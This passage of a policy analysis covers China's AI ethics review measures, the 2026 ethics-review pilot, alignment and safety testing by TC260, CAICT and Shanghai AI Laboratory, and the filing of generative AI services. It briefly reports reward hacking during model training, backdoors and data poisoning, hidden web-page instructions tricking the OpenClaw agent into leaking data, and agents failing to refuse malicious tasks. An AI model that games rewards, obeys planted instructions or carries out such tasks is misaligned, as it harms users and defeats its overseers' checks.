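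The company now has to apply for expert re-examination, because the model can influence public opinion. As a private company in Nanjing, it applies to the department that Jiangsu's government has put in charge of AI ethics. A state-owned company under the central government would apply to a national department instead. The provincial department organises a panel to check whether the committee's initial opinion followed the rules and was reasonable. If the company applied on 31 March, the panel's opinion is due by 30 April.

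The company's committee must then make the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The measures set no separate deadline for this decision. Even without extensions, the process could take about two months. If the committee approves the project, the company registers it on the national platform and the committee checks it at least every six months. A major change in the risks would require a new review and another expert panel.

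A company in Shenzhen would follow the same process but apply to Guangdong province, because the measures define "local" authorities as provincial-level departments. The ethics committee that Shenzhen's regulation calls for has no formal role in it.

Under an exception in Article 26, companies can skip expert re-examination if another procedure, such as the filing of generative AI services, already makes ethics a condition of approval or part of supervision. MIIT says this reduces the burden on companies. If the exception applied to the Nanjing model, the outside check could come shortly before launch instead of during development. A model kept for internal use might not need filing, in which case the exception would not let the company skip the expert panel's review.

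### How independent is the review?

A company's committee has a conflict of interest because the company funds and staffs it, and a rejection could delay or end a product the company has already spent money on. The project team writes the risk assessment, the committee chooses the review route, and appeals go back to the committee that made the decision. The requirement to protect the committee's independence helps, but the measures don't specify how a company should do this.

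Company review has a practical advantage because the committee is close to the engineers, can ask for internal records and can follow a project as it changes. A provincial department would struggle to do this for every AI project in Jiangsu or Guangdong.

For the riskiest work, expert re-examination addresses the conflict of interest. The province or national department organises the panel, so a company can't choose it. Geopolitechs argues that this arrangement places ethics review within organisations while preserving the state's "ultimate supervisory authority". The final measures also prevent a service centre from checking its own initial review, which the draft would have allowed.

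This safeguard works only if the company recognises that its project belongs on the list. The annex doesn't define how much influence over public opinion a model needs before re-examination becomes compulsory, so a company could decide that its model falls below that level, and officials might never see the project.

The list is also narrow. Neither a system built to find weaknesses in computer networks nor a model with advanced knowledge of dangerous viruses would automatically qualify for outside review. A general-purpose chatbot might qualify because it could influence public opinion, but that reason has little to do with its hacking or biological abilities.

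Even when a panel meets, it mainly examines the committee's opinion and doesn't have to repeat the company's tests or inspect the model. The province can also hand the work to a service centre. The rules on conflicting roles only bar a centre from both reviewing and re-examining the same project, so a centre that had advised the company on the project could apparently still re-examine it.

The outside panels add a check beyond self-regulation, mainly for models that might affect public opinion, people's minds or physical safety. For other AI projects, the company's own committee remains the main check.

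### The 2026 pilot

MIIT's general office began implementing the measures on 9 May 2026 with a notice announcing a pilot, which ran from 1 June to 30 November. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes the pilot as a programme for companies and research institutions in key industries.

Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the pilot would start only in provincial-level regions with national pilot zones for AI innovation and application, where the government promotes industrial uses of AI. Jiangsu qualifies because it has a zone in Nanjing, and the city government set out plans for it in *南京国家人工智能创新应用先导区建设实施方案* (2022). Shanghai appears to qualify through Pudong, which its AI regulation describes as a leading area for AI innovation and application.

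The fullest English account is SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, from a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. Each participating province had to nominate one or two cities and submit a plan by 20 May, 11 days after the notice. The work had four parts:

1. Provinces would refine their review rules, and cities would set up ways for their departments to work together.
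2. Organisations would establish ethics committees, and local authorities would build review and service centres.
3. Cities would carry out reviews, while provinces would organise at least three expert re-examinations.
4. National, provincial and city authorities would build a shared network for reporting ethical risks and giving early warnings.

The pilot also had to produce more than five standards, a database of ethical risk cases and technical tools for reviewers. The work would start from existing guidelines on AI ethics risk assessment and generative AI. Cities would test the procedures on real projects and help turn the ones that worked into technical standards. They would also try out certifying organisations' ethics management systems. To support the cities, MIIT's notice called for training materials, regular courses and a national service for monitoring ethical risks.

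These standards could add detail that Article 15 lacks, such as what evidence a developer needs to show that users can stop an AI system. Expert reviews could also help MIIT revise the national list, including by adding types of work it leaves out.

Three expert reviews per province is a low minimum. It would show whether officials could organise a panel and reach a decision, but give little idea of how they would handle dozens of applications. MIIT didn't set a minimum number of projects that companies had to reject or change, and such a minimum would have been a poor target.

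MIIT planned to track the ethics reviews and expert assessments each month during the pilot, and cities had to submit summary reports at the end. Places that performed well would receive public recognition, favourable policies and funding. Those rewards give local officials a reason to set up committees and complete reviews, but they also encourage cities to make their results look good.

On 26 August, MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin said that multiple cities were being organised to carry out AI ethics review and related services, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). His statement confirmed that the programme was under way, but the report did not name the cities, give the number of reviews or describe any decisions. The pilot ended only on 30 November, so early December is too soon to expect a full evaluation.

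On 27 November, in the pilot's last week, the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics (中国科技伦理学会) held its founding meeting at Fudan University in Shanghai. As Xinhua noted, the 2022 national opinions had called for such a society. It took more than four years to establish. Its first president, the computer scientist Mei Hong, said it would work on ethical norms and standards, professional advice and training. The society can help reviewers apply the rules more consistently, but it has no role in approving projects under the April measures.

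## Alignment and safety testing

Developers use alignment to shape how a model behaves, and testing to check whether the model behaves as intended. China's local policies contain little on alignment and much more on testing, though mostly as plans for facilities that companies may choose to use. The mandatory test for public chatbots is national, and critics argue that it puts political control first.

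### What alignment means in Chinese policy

Developers usually align a language model after its main training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The method works the same way whether they prefer answers that follow the user's request, avoid insults, or repeat the government's position on Taiwan. "Value alignment" (价值对齐) in a Chinese policy can therefore mean following human intentions, keeping to official political values, or both.

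Some Chinese institutions treat alignment and content control as different subjects. In 2023, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, published *大模型治理蓝皮报告*, a paper on governing large models. The paper lists value alignment and online content security as separate topics. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, the paper also supports RLHF as a way to pursue value alignment and notes that losing control of a large model could have catastrophic results.

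Others mix the two. FLAMES, a value-alignment benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers both general principles of harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. The Beijing company Zhipu AI mainly tried to make its models follow human intentions, but it defined safety in terms of harmful, toxic and controversial content. A local clause that mentioned only "alignment" would allow any of these approaches.

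### Alignment in the local texts

Concordia AI didn't quote any of the alignment clauses it found in local policies. Anhui's action plan for general-purpose AI, *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023), has no explicit alignment clause, so the remaining possible sources are Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Fujian.

Concordia AI may instead have counted looser wording. The Anhui plan and a draft Beijing plan, *北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）*, contain four phrases that are close in meaning to "alignment" or use similar words.

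| Text | Chinese | English | Probable meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anhui plan | 人类反馈数据的闭环能力 | Ability to work in a closed loop with human feedback data | Using feedback to make models more capable | Sets a goal |
| Anhui plan | 安全可控技术攻关 | Work on safe and controllable technology | Mostly protecting models from attack | Supports research |
| Draft Beijing plan | 可控内容生成 | Controllable content generation | Following instructions, keeping out forbidden content, or both | Supports research |
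| Draft Beijing plan | 多模态语义对齐 | Semantic alignment across types of data | Matching pictures with words, for example | Supports research |

None of the four obliges a developer to do anything.

The Anhui phrase on human feedback is the closest to alignment in the technical sense, because RLHF depends on such feedback. The stated purpose, however, is to keep raising the models' "level of intelligence" (智能水平). Training on feedback often also makes a model better at following instructions, so a generous reader could count the phrase as alignment. The phrase doesn't refer to political values.

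The word 可控 ("controllable") is weak evidence that the Anhui plan covers alignment. Elsewhere in the plan it appears in 自主可控, which means that China controls the hardware and software and doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. The plan's item on safety research lists four threats: inputs designed to fool a model, hidden backdoors, model theft, and a "bait attack" (药饵攻击), which is probably data poisoning. All four are attacks by outsiders. The item doesn't mention models that pursue goals their developers never intended, but it does call for forward-looking research (前瞻性研究) into the safety of new kinds of general-purpose AI, which could include alignment.

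The draft Beijing plan uses 对齐 ("alignment") only once, in reference to data. The same list includes controllable content generation, large-scale reasoning and cheaper training. A company could use controllable generation to produce text in the style customers request or to keep a chatbot away from banned subjects, and the draft doesn't prioritise either use. The final version, Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation Hub* (2023), is dated 30 May 2023 and may differ from the draft.

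Beijing's measures on general-purpose AI remain the most likely place for an explicit clause on alignment. Item 7 supports research on algorithms for large models, including ways of optimising their parameters. Alignment methods would fit there, but the Beijing Municipal Government's condensed English version doesn't mention them. It is also unclear whether Guangdong's November 2023 opinions cover alignment. A newspaper summary, given in English in InvestHK's *Guangdong issued “22 Implementation Opinions” on development of the General Artificial Intelligence Industry*, refers to "security and credibility technologies" but not to alignment. Beijing's measures and Guangdong's opinions are policy documents, so neither could bind a developer.

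National bodies had gone further by 2024. The National Natural Science Foundation of China invited applications for its first projects on value alignment, as part of a 3 million yuan programme that also covered other subjects. Scholars' proposals for a national AI law included a provision on aligning artificial general intelligence with human values. These proposals have no legal force.

### Local plans for testing

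The policies mention testing much more often than alignment. Local governments want good evaluation for commercial as well as safety reasons, because a company that buys a model needs to know how well it works. Most of the testing clauses serve both purposes, and some serve only the commercial one.

| Text | What it plans | What the tests would cover | Must companies take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
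| Draft Beijing plan (2023) | Benchmarks and a graded evaluation system | Trustworthiness | No |
| Beijing measures (2023) | Open platforms for automated evaluation | Models handling different types of data | No |
| Anhui plan (2023) | Open evaluation platform and a set of tools | Generality, efficiency, intelligence and robustness | No |
| Anhui plan (2023) | Safety tests before products reach the market | Not specified | Unclear |
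| Shanghai measures (2023) | National-level testing centre | Performance, safety, ethics and compatibility | No |
| Shanghai AI plan (2024) | Testing platform | AI agents, robots and other important uses | No |
| Draft Zhongguancun measures (2025) | Model evaluation platform, and a safety and ethics platform | Not specified | No |

The draft Beijing plan has the clearest safety purpose. It supports research on making AI systems stable, explainable, fair and safe, and calls for a scheme to grade and classify their trustworthiness (可信分级分类评测体系). It doesn't specify what grade an AI system would need, or what would happen to one that fell short.

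The evaluation tools in Anhui's plan focus more on performance than on safety. Of the four qualities they would measure, only robustness (whether a model still works when given unusual or hostile inputs) is mainly about safety. The plan encourages non-profit third parties to help set the evaluation standards. It also calls for a separate platform to test applications of large models for usability, compatibility and other qualities.

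The last part of the Anhui plan has the firmest wording on testing in any of these policy documents. It calls for stronger market enforcement and "safety testing of related products before they go on the market" (相关产品上市前的安全测试). This could be the basis for a real check on new models, but the plan doesn't identify the products, the tests or the body that would run them, and there is no penalty for selling an untested product. The clause counts as "support" because it is in an action plan.

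Shanghai's wording on AI testing became less focused on safety. The 2023 measures from 上海市经济和信息化委员会 planned a centre whose tests would include safety and ethics, and encouraged (鼓励) large-model developers to use it. In December 2024 the city government's general office issued a broader AI plan, *关于人工智能“模塑申城”的实施方案* (2024). Its item on testing covers standards, test data, and a platform for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied AI such as robots, but doesn't mention safety, although a faulty agent or robot can do more direct damage than a faulty chatbot. The new plan didn't cancel the earlier centre's safety work, so this may be a change in emphasis more than in policy.

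Draft measures from Zhongguancun Science City, a technology district in Beijing, propose supporting a platform for evaluating large models and, listed separately, one for safety and ethics (*中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*, 2025). The draft also offers up to 300 million yuan a year in subsidies for computing power and up to 50 million for data.

Platforms also need people who know how to run the tests. AI safety governance is one of four specialisms in which AI engineers can qualify under Beijing's rules on professional titles, *北京市人工智能专业职称评价办法* (2026). It covers safety testing of data, algorithms, models and content, as well as ethics review. Engineers can rise from assistant to the highest senior grade. The rules give this work a recognised career path alongside building models or chips, but they don't require any company to hire a safety tester.

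None of these texts makes certification by a third party compulsory.

### Testing bodies with local backing

China didn't set up a national AI safety institute when Britain and the United States did in late 2023. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey published in late 2024, looked for government-linked Chinese bodies doing similar work. Several of the most promising are in Beijing and Shanghai. Most of the 11 leading research groups on frontier AI safety that Concordia AI identified that year are also in these two cities. "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models, and specialised models with dangerous uses.

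**Shanghai AI Laboratory** is a government-backed research institution that mainly supports the AI industry. Its widely used OpenCompass platform compares models on many benchmarks, including some for truthfulness and resistance to attack. Its SALAD-Bench is closer to the work of a safety institute and covers biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks, malicious software and psychological manipulation as well as toxic content. A model that refuses to discuss Taiwan but gives useful advice on making a chemical weapon should do badly on part of it.

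Developers that have such a benchmark may still release a model without using it. When the laboratory published its own InternLM2 model, it reported using a new version of RLHF to reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers want. Concordia AI found that the technical report didn't show how the laboratory measured the reduction, and that the reported tests mainly measured performance.

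The laboratory's work for the city also includes ordinary commercial evaluation. *“2025金融大模型评测体系”发布* (乔, 2025) reports that in late 2025 the laboratory and the Shanghai company Kupasi released a new system for evaluating AI models in finance, with a test report and a dataset. A deputy director of the city's Party finance office spoke at the launch. The organisers listed safety and trustworthiness among the improvements, but the main purpose was to help financial firms choose models and cut costs.

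**The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence**, also government-backed, develops large models and runs an evaluation platform, FlagEval, which includes some safety tests. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* rates the academy's work bringing Chinese and foreign scientists together as a bigger contribution to safety than its technical research.

A newer body, the Beijing AI Safety Institute, published a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly through China in early 2026. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, reported this alongside warnings from several national agencies about malicious plug-ins and about hidden instructions on web pages that could trick the agent into leaking data. A security audit addresses those problems but does not test whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

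In September 2025, a laboratory for generative AI safety and development opened in Guangdong, in Shenzhen's Hetao zone on the border with Hong Kong. The laboratory's name pairs safety with development, much as the local policies do. Government departments and companies including Tencent and the carmaker XPeng sent representatives to the opening, according to HTCZ's *GBA lab for generative AI safety and development inaugurated* (2025), from the zone's website.

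"Government-backed" can cover both city and national funding, so these bodies are only partial evidence of local spending on safety. They do give local officials a source of technical help. Officials in a province without such a laboratory would probably have to rely more on national bodies.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT, one of the most active national testers, has published more detailed results than most. Companies can voluntarily register their products for testing, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises the results.

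ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu that CAICT released in July 2025. CAICT rated one model as "controllable risk", three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model, a type that works through a problem step by step before answering, produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. Most of the published results don't name individual models, so customers can't tell which two were rated high-risk.

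CAICT's first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. A test that checks only what a model writes could miss this problem.

The institution has admitted that testing is becoming harder. Its own *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) adds that traditional management methods fit AI poorly.

### The national test for generative AI

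Local cyberspace offices rely on a test from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 issued the first version as a technical document in February 2024 and then turned it into a national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The test results are used in the filing of AI services.

The standard lists 31 main safety and security risks, according to China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. Violations of "core socialist values" (社会主义核心价值观), the Communist Party's official list of national and personal virtues, come first. Such violations include endangering national security, undermining national unity and promoting extremism. Other risks are closer to international practice. The earlier version also tested for bias and violations of privacy.

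A company has to deal with these risks at two main stages:

1. **Before training**, it filters the data and follows set methods for labelling it. Under the 2024 version, it also had to check a sample of the data against a pass mark.
2. **Before release**, it asks the model questions from a test bank and checks whether the answers are acceptable. The bank must have at least 2,000 questions and cover every language and type of content the service offers. The company has to update it at least once a month.

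If a company divided 2,000 questions evenly among the 31 risks, each would get about 65. That is enough to catch a chatbot that often gives unacceptable answers on a subject, but could easily miss a failure that appears only once in a thousand conversations. The monthly updates help because a developer can't rely on training a model to memorise one fixed set of answers.

#### A pass-or-fail calculation

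The 2024 version of the standard required a company to check at least 4,000 samples of training data, at least 96% of which had to be acceptable. The current standard may set a different pass mark.

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has 10 million documents for training a chatbot. It draws 4,000 at random and has reviewers read them. The number that must be acceptable is:

4,000 × 0.96 = 3,840

The data passes if the reviewers accept 3,850 documents, a rate of 96.25%, but fails if they accept 3,830, a rate of 95.75%. It can therefore pass even if the reviewers reject up to 160 documents.

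The sample is large enough that luck matters little. If 97% of all the documents were acceptable, the company would expect to find about 3,880 good ones, give or take 11, and would almost certainly pass. If only 95% were acceptable, it would expect about 3,800, give or take 14, and would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of reaching 3,840.

Data that barely meets the required pass rate could still contain 400,000 unacceptable documents out of 10 million. The pass rate also gives every document the same weight, so an insulting joke and a recipe for a nerve agent would each count as one failure out of 160, although the recipe could do far more harm. A pass rate is therefore a reasonable way to control common problems with limited effects, but not rare and very dangerous ones.

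### TC260's work on wider risks

TC260 also published a broader document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, and released version 2.0 a year later. The 2024 version covers bias, misinformation and cybersecurity, as well as the risks that AI could escape human control or make biological and chemical weapons easier to build. The framework is voluntary, and companies can use it to plan their safety work, but it has no pass mark like the one in the generative AI test.

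The committee planned to turn the framework into detailed standards, which it listed in January 2025. In March 2026 it set up a separate working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou has spoken publicly about severe AI risks, including loss of control. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

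Zhou's appointment gives the head of a Shanghai laboratory a direct role in writing national standards. This may spread the laboratory's methods across China more than any clause in Shanghai's own policies. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and safety guardrails, which are technical limits on what a model will do. Biological weapons and loss of control are not separate priorities, though both could fall under those two.

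### Do the tests mostly measure political content?

Alex Colville of China Media Project argues that the standard protects users but gives priority to the political security of the regime. Colville was responding to foreign researchers and developers who see Chinese and Western views on AI safety converging. They include Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic.

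Colville's best evidence is a set of sample questions that was marketed as a supplement to the standard and co-written by one of the main bodies behind it. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk. Academic research or public art could count as extremism. The set isn't part of the standard, but it gives a good idea of how at least one drafter understood the rules.

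Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead described the government's work to protect ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also promoted government ones. Asked about Taiwan's democratization, Zhipu's model denied that it had happened. These answers show political limits affecting responses to harmless requests, but a handful of questions can't show how often this happens or what else the companies test for.

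The history of the standard supports Colville's argument. The 2024 version mentioned long-term risks such as deception, self-replication, cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, but Concordia AI pointed out that it had no concrete measures against them. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that the first draft of the national standard then left out long-term risks altogether.

The case for convergence rests largely on voluntary work. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a safety pledge that included red-teaming, which means testing their models by trying to make them misbehave. Singer saw this as a "surprising consensus" with foreign developers on safeguards. Colville replied that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the TC260 standard, and concluded that the pledge probably reflects the same political idea of safety. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a company has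 to satisfy the regulator on political content whatever it thinks about biological weapons, and it could sincerely test for both.

SALAD-Bench has included biological, chemical and cyber risks since 2024. In February 2026 CAICT added a section on frontier safety to its own benchmark, covering deception, loss of control, self-awareness in models and misuse in dangerous fields. Including a risk in a benchmark doesn't by itself show that anyone has tested for it. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of its new benchmark, and AI Safety in China found it unclear when CAICT would test for the frontier risks and publish the results.

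Colville is therefore mostly right about the compulsory test, but the criticism doesn't apply to all Chinese safety testing. Government-backed institutions take dangerous abilities seriously enough to write tests for them, but the rules don't require companies to use them. In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has worked on proposals for a national AI law, said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming. They depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

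None of the local rules in Shenzhen, Shanghai, Beijing or Anhui requires developers to test a model for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or for signs that it might escape human control. Anhui comes closest with its tests before products reach the market, but it doesn't specify what to test for. The policies of Guangdong, Zhejiang and Fujian could at most support such tests.

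## Supervision before an AI service is released

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in China, it usually has to register the service on a government list. The provincial cyberspace office takes the application, and the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) completes the registration. Several cities have also written their own rules on releasing AI products. Most of these rules make it easier to try new products, and the stricter ones depend on procedures that the cities left to be written later.

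### How a chatbot gets onto the list

Article 17 of the 2023 generative AI measures requires a safety assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力), meaning that it could shape what people think or get them to act together. Article 17 doesn't set out the steps. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解石坡 and 赵攀, 2023), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, describes the assessment and filing as the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products.

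*广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province, distinguishes two filings with similar names. The large-model filing (大模型备案) delays a launch because companies must make it before the service goes online. The algorithm filing doesn't, since it is due within ten working days after the service starts.

Take a company in Guangzhou that has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot to help with homework. The large-model filing has five steps:

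1. **Self-assessment.** The company checks its training data and the chatbot's answers against the national standard, and writes up the results.
2. **Application.** It submits the material to Guangdong's cyberspace office.
3. **Provincial review.** Staff go through the documents. They can also put their own questions to the chatbot and ask the company to explain or correct what they find.
4. **Referral.** The provincial office passes the application up to the national CAC, which works with other departments on the filing.
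5. **Publication.** The CAC adds the chatbot to its public list with a filing number. The company then has to display the model's name and the number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

The first step matters a lot because provincial staff can try only a small share of the questions that users will ask. It also depends on the company's own diligence. In the introduction to its translation of the current standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Georgetown's CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, such as those on personal and copyrighted training data, when Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

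The Chinese word for filing, 备案, normally means putting something on record. For a public chatbot, the procedure works more like a licence because the service must be on the list before launch. App stores had begun restricting access to such services before the measures took effect in August 2023. On 31 July 2023, one leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services and told developers that such services needed permits to operate in China.

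Filing can affect foreign companies long before they apply. Sabio warns in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that it can affect a product's architecture, where it runs, how it moderates content and which Chinese company operates it. The guide appears on the website of AppInChina, which sells help with entering the Chinese market and so has reason to stress the difficulty, but most of those choices would be expensive to change just before a launch.

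#### An extra check for AI companions

Since July 2026, provincial offices have also had duties under the national measures on human-like AI. These measures cover services that imitate a person's character and maintain an emotional relationship with the user, such as virtual partners. They exclude ordinary customer service bots, question-answering tools and work assistants.

According to 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a later Han Kun survey of China's AI rules, the provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office when it:

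- launches a companion service or adds companion features
- makes a major change to the service through new technology
- reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- runs a service that may threaten national security or the public interest

The CAC can add further triggers. Under the user thresholds, the provincial office becomes involved again after launch if a small app grows large. Filing has no user threshold, although providers must report changes to their algorithm filings.

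### The shorter route for apps built on filed models

Many companies build apps on a model they pay to access rather than training their own. If that model is already on the list of filed services, the app needs only registration (登记), which the local cyberspace office handles itself, according to the national regulator (国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

| | Filing (备案) | Registration (登记) |
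|---|---|---|
| Typical service | A chatbot running on the company's own model | A travel planner that calls a filed model |
| Who completes it | National CAC, after the provincial office passes on the application | Local cyberspace office |
| What the company shows users | Model name and filing number | Model name and registration number |

Registration saves the authorities from testing the same model hundreds of times. It works well if the app behaves much like the underlying model. A travel planner may behave differently, because its developer can give the model new instructions, connect it to a database or let it make bookings. Some of the risks that CAICT found in agents, such as carrying out malicious tasks, depend on these additions.

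The rule covers apps that "directly" (直接) call a filed model, through an application programming interface (API) or by other means. A company that retrained the model on its own data would probably need a new filing, but the CAC's notice doesn't define which changes to a model require one.

### How fast the list has grown

By the end of 2025 the authorities had completed 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC has published new figures every two months since then. The table combines the CAC's latest notice with two Digital Policy Alert entries, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) for January and February and another for March and April, and two reports from 第一财经 (Yicai's Chinese edition), *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026)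 and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Period | New filings | Total filings | New registrations | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

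There were 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Registrations grew even faster, from 46 in January and February to 224 in September and October. Local offices are therefore clearing more services without referring each one to the national CAC.

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a debate over whether Chinese regulators are putting "AI in chains" or giving it a "helping hand", and points out that most of the debate has been about the wording of the rules. The list of filed services has grown to more than 1,200, which makes the strongest form of the "chains" view hard to defend. But the totals leave out companies that failed, gave up or are still waiting, so they can't show how strict the check is or how much a chatbot had to change to pass it.

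### Differences between provinces

Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai account for roughly three-fifths of all filings. Beijing had completed 325 by 28 October (京报网, *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026). Guangdong reached 266 on 24 November (第一财经, *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), and Shanghai had 213 by 11 November (财联社, *上海：新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026).

Beijing's lead has narrowed in relative terms. In January, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) put the city's share of the country's filed models at 30%. By the end of October, it was about 26%.

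Beijing and Shanghai have now registered more services than they have filed. Beijing had registered 352 by 19 November (第一财经, *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026), and Shanghai had registered 278 a week later (第一财经, *上海市新增14款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026). Guangdong had registered only 47 by 20 April, about 9% of the national total at the time, even though it has close to a fifth of the filings. Its companies may be more likely to train their own models, or its cyberspace office may send more of them through the full procedure. The counts aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and the April figure is now old.

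#### Speed

The local announcements don't necessarily show how fast each office works. Beijing had 257 filings on 15 July (网信北京's *北京市新增1款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026)) and 325 in late October, an increase of between four and five a week. Shanghai had 205 on 9 September (界面新闻's *上海市新增17款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026)) and added only eight in the next nine weeks.

The comparison is misleading, though, because the offices announce filings in uneven batches. Shanghai's 9 September announcement alone added 17. Guangdong announced three new filings on 11 November (第一财经, *广东省新增3款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026) and another 36 less than two weeks later. The announcements also don't say when each company applied. A province with many filings may have a quick office or just many AI companies.

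#### Guidance and money

Beijing and Guangzhou both help companies with the filing procedure. Beijing's filing announcements include a telephone number for advice and applications. The line is open for four and a half hours each working day. Guangzhou's guide explains the different procedures and lists the documents for an algorithm filing: a signed commitment, an account of how the company manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the information it will make public.

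Local governments mainly fund the building and use of AI. Shanghai's 2026 subsidy round again offers vouchers for computing power, models and training data (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). These vouchers are not given for completing a filing, but a company that used them to build a public chatbot would still have to file it.

Officials have a political reason to want more filings even without a subsidy, because filing, a safety check, has also become a measure of industrial success. *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?* (张, 余 and 张, 2026), a Xinhua survey of provincial work reports, lists Beijing's first place in the number of filed models among the AI industry's achievements of 2025, alongside Zhejiang's growth in AI revenue.

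This could make a provincial office less willing to hold up a local company, particularly since the office answers to the provincial Party committee as well as the CAC. For filings, the national CAC can still catch a weak application. Registrations, the fastest-growing part of the system, don't get this second review.

### What local rules add to the national procedure

Shenzhen and Shanghai wrote their rules on release in 2022, before the national filing system for generative AI existed. Their regulations cover AI in general, including products unrelated to chatbots.

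| Local rule | Who decides | On what test | Adds or removes a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen's risk tiers | City government and its departments | Risk, type of use and reach | Adds one for high-risk uses |
| Shenzhen's product trials | Not specified | Low risk, and an advanced international standard where no Chinese one exists | Removes a barrier |
| Shanghai's graded management | City government | Necessity, legitimacy and controllability | Adds a review for listed products |
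| Shanghai's sandbox | City government and its departments | Not specified | Could relax checks during a trial |
| Beijing's Zhongguancun pilot | Not specified | Not specified | Could relax local supervision |
| Hangzhou's robot regulation | City government and its departments | In the draft, the robot's intelligence and where it works | Could do both |

#### Shenzhen

Under Article 66, Shenzhen sorts AI applications into risk tiers based on how risky they are, where people use them and how many people they affect. Only applications in the high-risk tier need an assessment in advance.

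The regulation gives no examples of high-risk or low-risk systems, though one that reads cancer scans would presumably be high-risk and a music recommender low-risk. It also doesn't specify whether the company, an outside laboratory or a city department carries out the assessment, or what result would stop a release. It is unclear whether the city government wrote the separate measures meant to fill in these details, and without them companies have few specific requirements to follow.

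China often lacks a national or local standard for a new product, which can make the product hard to test or sell. Under Article 44 of the regulation, a low-risk AI product without such a standard "shall be allowed" (in CSET's translation) to undergo trials if it meets advanced international standards. The rule excludes areas that involve national security, the public interest or people's personal safety. An earpiece that translates speech would probably qualify, while an automatic braking system would not.

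Article 44 doesn't specify who must judge whether the earpiece is low-risk and whether the foreign standard is good enough. Its clearest effect is that the lack of a Chinese standard is no longer a reason to refuse a trial. Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022) opened with this permission and covered the ethics rules later, which fits the regulation's main purpose.

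The central authorities had encouraged this kind of experiment. In a plan issued in October 2020, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council asked Shenzhen to explore new fields, including AI and self-driving vehicles, ahead of the rest of the country. The official explanation of the regulation cites that plan as a reason to use the city's special economic zone powers.

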